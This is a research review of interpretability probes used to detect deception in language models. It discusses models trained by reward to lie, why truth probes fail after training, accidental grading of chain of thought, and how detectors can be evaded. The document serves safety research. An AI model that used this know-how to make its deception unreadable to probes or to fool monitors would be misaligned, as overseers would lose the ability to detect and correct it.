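Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, makes the case for research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He points out that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Developers accept this risk when they train on behaviour, and experiments are needed to show whether internal measures are more fragile. Internal measures may also make some goals easier to specify, such as having a model behave well for the right reasons and not only because it thinks someone is watching.

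Nanda expects the danger of training on probe scores to depend on the alternatives open to the model. Training tends to take the easiest route, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the intended behaviour is to learn. The contrast between *Features as Rewards* and SOLiD fits this view.

He worries more about developers who keep retraining a probe while the model trains, because this could eventually produce a model that no probe can read. A developer who trained against a frozen probe could probably still fit a new one afterwards. The fairness experiments partly support both points, since training against an adversary that kept learning made race harder to recover but not impossible.

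Nanda thinks that training on a probe's score without its gradient is less likely to break the probe than training with the gradient. A commenter on Nanda's post expects the opposite, arguing that a gradient would probably defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the model something that also defeats others. None of the experiments described here settles this, because none compares the two methods on the same task. According to another comment, an ordinary reward model is already much like a probe, since it applies a linear layer to a language model's final activations, and developers have trained on reward models for years.

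A more practical objection is that research that makes these training methods work could lead companies to adopt them before anyone has a detector they trust to check the results. The critic who raises it expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has shown that it makes models hide their behaviour from detectors. Nanda replies that interpretability covers many techniques, so others may still work if linear probes fail, and that measuring the danger is itself a research priority.

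He also doubts that the tools are good enough to serve as a final test, since he knows of no lie detector he trusts. He wrote that internal measures had not yet done anything important apart from detecting misuse, but they have since become more important. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI now runs classifiers on the activations at every token its more capable models generate during reinforcement learning with tools, and automated investigators examine anything flagged. Training that damaged these classifiers would now weaken a safeguard in daily use.

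In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire accepts that simply training a model to lower a probe's score will teach it to fool the probe. It says that better methods avoid "fighting backprop", meaning that they don't try to block something the rest of training pushes the model to learn, and gives the frozen-copy reward as one example. To preserve an independent test, it suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training tools must take little compute because they run constantly, whereas a test before release can use slower and more thorough ones.

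The two sets may not be fully independent. Goodfire concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, so a change in representation could defeat several at once. It has more hope for tools such as activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire describes all of these solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a leading model. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that its methods are safe. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of four outside assessors in November 2026.

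OpenAI takes the cautious side in a similar dispute about chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' summary, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these include that automated graders should not be given this reasoning. If the reasoning can't affect the reward, training doesn't directly favour reasoning that looks harmless to a monitor.

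The rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders saw the chain of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The review assesses OpenAI's evidence that this did not make the models harder to monitor, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis.

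## How to interpret a probe that fails after training

A deception probe can fail after training while the truth is still easy to read from the model's activations. This can happen if the probe's labels never distinguished the truth from something else. Concluding from the failure that the model has learned to obscure the truth in its activations therefore assumes that the probe measured the truth in the first place.

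### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one letter, using a code that changes on every trial (for example, L for 0 and K for 1), so no letter always stands for the same answer.

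| Who asks | Secret bit | True answer | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a developer fits a truth probe on the ally trials, where the model is honest. The true answer and the prescribed answer are the same on those trials, so a probe for the prescribed answer would be trained on the same labels and come out identical. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two labels perfect aliasing. The developer can't tell which answer the probe tracks by testing it on more ally trials, because the two labels agree on those as well.

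### Why the two scores add up to one

On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. Take four invented rival trials and the scores that an ally-fitted probe gives them:

| Trial | True answer | Prescribed answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

The AUROC for the truth is the fraction of pairs in which a trial whose true answer is 1 (A or B) scores higher than a trial whose true answer is 0 (C or D). This happens in only one of the four pairs, B and D, so the AUROC is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, C and D are the positive cases, so the other three pairs count as correct and the AUROC is 0.75.

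Every pair counts towards one AUROC or the other, and a tie adds half to each, so the two always sum to one. A truth AUROC of 0.006 is therefore the same result as an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

An AUROC close to zero also shows that the probe still responds to something related to the truth. A probe with no information about the bit would have an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.006 means that the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.994.

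### The truth was still readable

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to play the game by reinforcement learning. The reward was +1 for telling an ally the truth, −1 for lying to an ally, +1.5 for lying to a rival and −2 for telling a rival the truth. In three separate training runs, the model learned to answer every test question from a rival falsely and almost every question from an ally truthfully.

Jayabahu then fitted two kinds of truth probe to the activations just before the model's answer. The first kind used only ally trials, while the second used both ally and rival trials, all labelled with the true bit (called mixed-context fitting). The table shows both probes' final-layer AUROCs on held-out rival trials for Gemma and some of the other models.

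| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-context probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward with larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, only told to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
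| Mistral-7B, trained by reward | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed-context linear probe could still read the bit perfectly from the activations on which the ally-fitted probe failed. A developer who had only the ally-fitted probe might have concluded that Gemma had stopped representing the truth.

The fourth row is strong evidence that the probe's failure is not learned concealment. That version of Gemma was not trained in the game, only told to deceive rivals, and its ally-fitted probe failed almost as badly. In a simpler version of the game, eight pairs of models played perfectly, and every probe had an AUROC of 0.000 at the answer, whether reward or an instruction had produced the deception. Two Llama models outside these pairs seemed to differ, with an AUROC of 0.000 for the one trained by reward and at least 0.985 for the one told to lie, but the instructed model also played less reliably.

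The mixed-context probe is not just the ally-fitted probe reversed. Reversing a probe would turn its direction by 180°, but the two fitted directions were 54° to 58° apart at the final layer in the four models compared. A reversed probe would also get ally trials wrong. The mixed-context probe should get trials from both contexts right, since it was fitted to both, but Jayabahu did not keep its scores on unseen ally trials, so this is unconfirmed.

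### When the ambiguity does no harm

Ambiguous labels don't determine which of the two properties a probe will track. In the last two rows of the table, the ally-fitted probe still tracked the truth fairly well. The models in those rows had learned to give every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time because the bit was random. They could easily be mistaken for models that had partly learned to deceive, so Jayabahu recommends reporting the deception rate separately for each value of the true bit.

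Neither the deception rate nor the model's confidence in its answers reliably predicted which probes would fail. However, in every model that answered at least 98% of allies truthfully and at least 99% of rivals falsely, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 or lower at the final layer.

The layer a probe reads also matters. In Gemma, the ally-fitted probe worked well up to about layer 16 of 42 and reversed its ranking only in the later layers. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar pattern in models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. The paper pointed out that a probe fitted on Alice's answers could be learning either the correct answer or whatever the model was about to say.

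On Bob's prompts, these probes usually still gave the correct answer in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. Results were less predictable in later layers. A middle-layer probe may therefore avoid the problem, but a developer needs examples where the labels conflict to check.

### Ambiguous labels in lie detectors

Lie detectors fitted on ordinary text have similar problems, even when nobody has trained the model against them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the usual test, each false answer follows the character's prompt and each true one follows an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe can do well by telling the prompts apart. To rule this out, they also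 placed both answers after the character's prompt.

In a further test, the true answer breaks an instruction. For example, the model has to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" as more truthful than "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
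|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, including cases where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes they tested scored below 0.5 in the last test, and the exception ranked answers the wrong way round in ordinary role-play too. These probes seem to respond partly to whether the model is following its instructions, which usually coincides with honesty.

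The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, which applies the same idea as mixed-context fitting. Its perfect score is unsurprising because they chose training data that included this conflict. The 0.976 is better evidence because the probe was not trained on role-play, though role-play involves much the same conflict. The researchers expect other confusions to remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for specific confusions, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

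Probes for correct answers can have the same fault. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models whether their own answers were right and looked at the cases where they were confidently mistaken. A probe fitted to separate correct from incorrect answers ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. This happened in all eight tests on a new subject, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. The probes tracked the model's opinion of its answers more than whether they were correct. This might be useful in a lie detector, but a developer who relied on such a probe to catch errors would miss many that the model is confident about.

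### Measuring the ambiguity

Developers can check for this problem before fitting a probe. Many deception probes learn to tell whether the prompt asked for honesty or deception, and developers then use them to detect lies. Jayabahu derives how often these two labels agree when a model writes its own answers and receives each instruction equally often:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive].

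In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of relevant trials when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive. Labels based on its instructions therefore matched labels based on its behaviour in ½ × (0.882 + 0.688) ≈ 78.5% of cases. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so its two sets of labels matched completely.

If a model lies exactly when told to, no number of trials can show whether a probe detects lies or instructions to lie, because the labels for the two always agree. If the labels agree on 95% of trials, a developer needs about 500 trials to get at least 25 where they disagree. At 99% agreement, the developer needs about 2,500. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports many disagreements, because models told to deceive often gave correct answers, and the probes tracked the instruction rather than whether the model lied.

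### When refitting creates a difference

Comparing probes before and after training can also be misleading. If researchers fit a new probe to each version of a model, the probes may differ even where the models are the same.

Jayabahu tested this without training the model. He gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, ranging from a mild hint to a strict rule. When he fitted a new probe on ally trials for each wording, AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When he instead fitted one probe under a reference wording and applied it unchanged to the other 14, it scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The low scores from the refitted probes are therefore not good evidence that some wordings made the model conceal the truth.

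For one wording, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080 on the same rival trials, although both classified unseen ally trials perfectly. The activations were identical, so the difference came entirely from the probes. Refitted probes also scored 0.998 under one wording and 0.080 under another, although the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate under both (80.3% and 80.5%).

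The frozen probe isn't always the better guide. Jayabahu also applied mixed-context probes from the game to a version in which the model had to work out the bit. One of them fell to 0.282, while a new probe for that version reached 1.000, so the information was still there even though the old direction did not carry over. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, likewise found that frozen and refitted probes gave different results about how models changed during post-training, so researchers should report both.

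This is another reason to be cautious about Wehner and Fritz's retrained toxicity probes, one of which did worse than an older probe on the same model.

A probe can also keep working after a large change in representation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that further training rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on the prompt set used to fit them. In the distilled models, the rotation alone would have left 82% to 86% of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts along the old direction, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. When two groups are far apart, a probe can lose some of the separation and still rank them well.

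### Readable, worked out or used

Jayabahu's main result is about a fact stated in the prompt, so the mixed-context probe may have detected a stored copy of that text. Its output would then be little evidence of what the model believed or worked out.

In the version where the model has to work out the bit, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule, such as "the bit is 1 if queue P is shorter than queue Q". In a Gemma model told to deceive, the bit was not readable up to layer 16, but by layer 24 the mixed-context probe scored 1.000. A bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4, so the delay suggests that the probe was not reading a copied answer. However, this model lied to only 54.5% of rivals and gave 73.3% of allies the right answer. Jayabahu tried three times to train a model by reward to deceive reliably in this version, and failed each time.

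This version also shows why a failed linear probe doesn't prove that information is missing. At layers 8 and 16, probes identified with perfect accuracy which queue was longer and which rule applied, and these two facts together determine the bit. A linear probe for the bit itself performed at chance because no weighted sum of the two facts gives the right answer in every case. A non-linear probe might have succeeded.

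Some of the improvement from mixed-context fitting could come from extra data, because the mixed-context probe was fitted on 700 examples and the ally-fitted probe on about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them with equal amounts of data. Mixed-context fitting also needs labelled examples of the model's deception, which a developer may not have.

A model may not use information that a probe can read perfectly. Jayabahu tested this by steering, which means adding each probe's direction to the activations and observing the answers. In the Gemma model trained by reward, steering along the mixed-context direction made at most 2 of 1,000 false answers truthful. In the version told to deceive, the mixed-context direction influenced answers less than the ally-fitted direction, although its probe measured the truth better. As the strength of the push varied, the share of truthful answers to rivals when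 the bit was 1 ranged from 36.5% to 52.4% with the mixed-context direction and from 16.1% to 92.9% with the ally-fitted direction.

This does not prove that the model does not use the bit. When Jayabahu deleted the mixed-context direction, the model behaved as before, but a new probe could still read the bit perfectly from what remained. The experiment therefore could not show whether the model's behaviour depended on the bit.

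A correct probe on a wrong answer also doesn't show that the model lost the information on the way to its output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example. Suppose a model always gives option 0 a score of 0, and gives option 1 a score of −1 when option 1 is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always chooses option 0. A probe on its activations could identify the right option every time, even when the model is wrong, but so could anyone who looked at the score for option 1. The information reached the output scores but didn't change the model's choice.

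### Five explanations for a failed probe

The table below combines evidence from several lines of research, and no single study has run all these tests on one model. "Fails" means the AUROC drops. A detector can also stop flagging anything because all its scores have shifted, in which case a new threshold may be enough. For example, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that changing the prompt format shifted a truth probe's scores but not its direction.

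In the table, the retrained probe learns from the old training examples, run through the trained model. The mixed-context probe learns from the trained model's own answers, labelled as honest or deceptive. "Old texts" are fixed examples from before training.

| Explanation | Frozen probe | Held-out probe | Retrained probe | Mixed-context probe | Independent behavioural check | What these tests cannot rule out |
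|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour changed | Works on old texts, may fail on new ones | Works on old texts, may fail on new ones | Works on old texts | Works if enough bad cases remain | Finds less bad behaviour, or a new kind | Evasion by writing different text |
| Direction moved | Fails even on old texts | Usually fails too | Works | Works | Finds that the behaviour persists | Evasion by changing the activations |
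| Labels were ambiguous | Works where the labels agree, may fall below 0.5 where they conflict | The same, if its labels share the ambiguity | May work or fail, and can vary between fits | Works | Finds deception where the labels conflict | A moved direction, if the retrained probe works |
| Information no longer linearly readable | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Finds that the behaviour persists | Thorough evasion, or too little data to fit a probe |
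| Detector is being evaded | Fails if training used it | May work or fail | May work or fail | May work or fail | Finds that the behaviour persists | A moved direction, or information that is no longer linearly readable |

Evasion is the hardest explanation to establish because no pattern of results is unique to it. In an experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the frozen probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers both fell during training until the probe flagged nothing, though a new probe could still have separated the two. Ordinary drift can look the same, so the developer still needs a control model trained without the probe. Duan's method of realigning old probes corrects for the drift but doesn't show what caused it.

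If every probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the probes may have had too few examples. A frozen probe's failure alone is even weaker evidence that the information is gone. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) found that removing the numbers from a list of sentences cut the accuracy of frozen probes from 20.6–28.9% to about 12%. The paper warns that such a failure doesn't establish that the information is gone.

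If a mixed-context probe works where the old one failed, the direction may have moved, the old labels may have been ambiguous, or the model may have evaded only the old probe. To check for ambiguous labels, a developer can tell the original model to deceive and apply the old probe. If the probe already fails there, as Jayabahu's did on the Gemma model that had only been told to deceive, further training isn't needed to explain the failure.

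If the behavioural check misses the same lies as the training reward, the developer will wrongly choose the first explanation in the table.

Researchers can also use the table to choose what to try next with the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie. The training used no detector, so evasion is an unlikely explanation, and retrained probes also did badly, so a moved direction is unlikely too. That leaves ambiguous labels and information that a linear probe can no longer read. Researchers could fit a probe on honest answers and lies from organisms with some of the seven hidden behaviours and test it on organisms with the others. If the probe worked, the old training examples would be largely to blame. If it failed even on new lies of the kinds it had learned from, the information would probably no longer be linearly readable at that layer.
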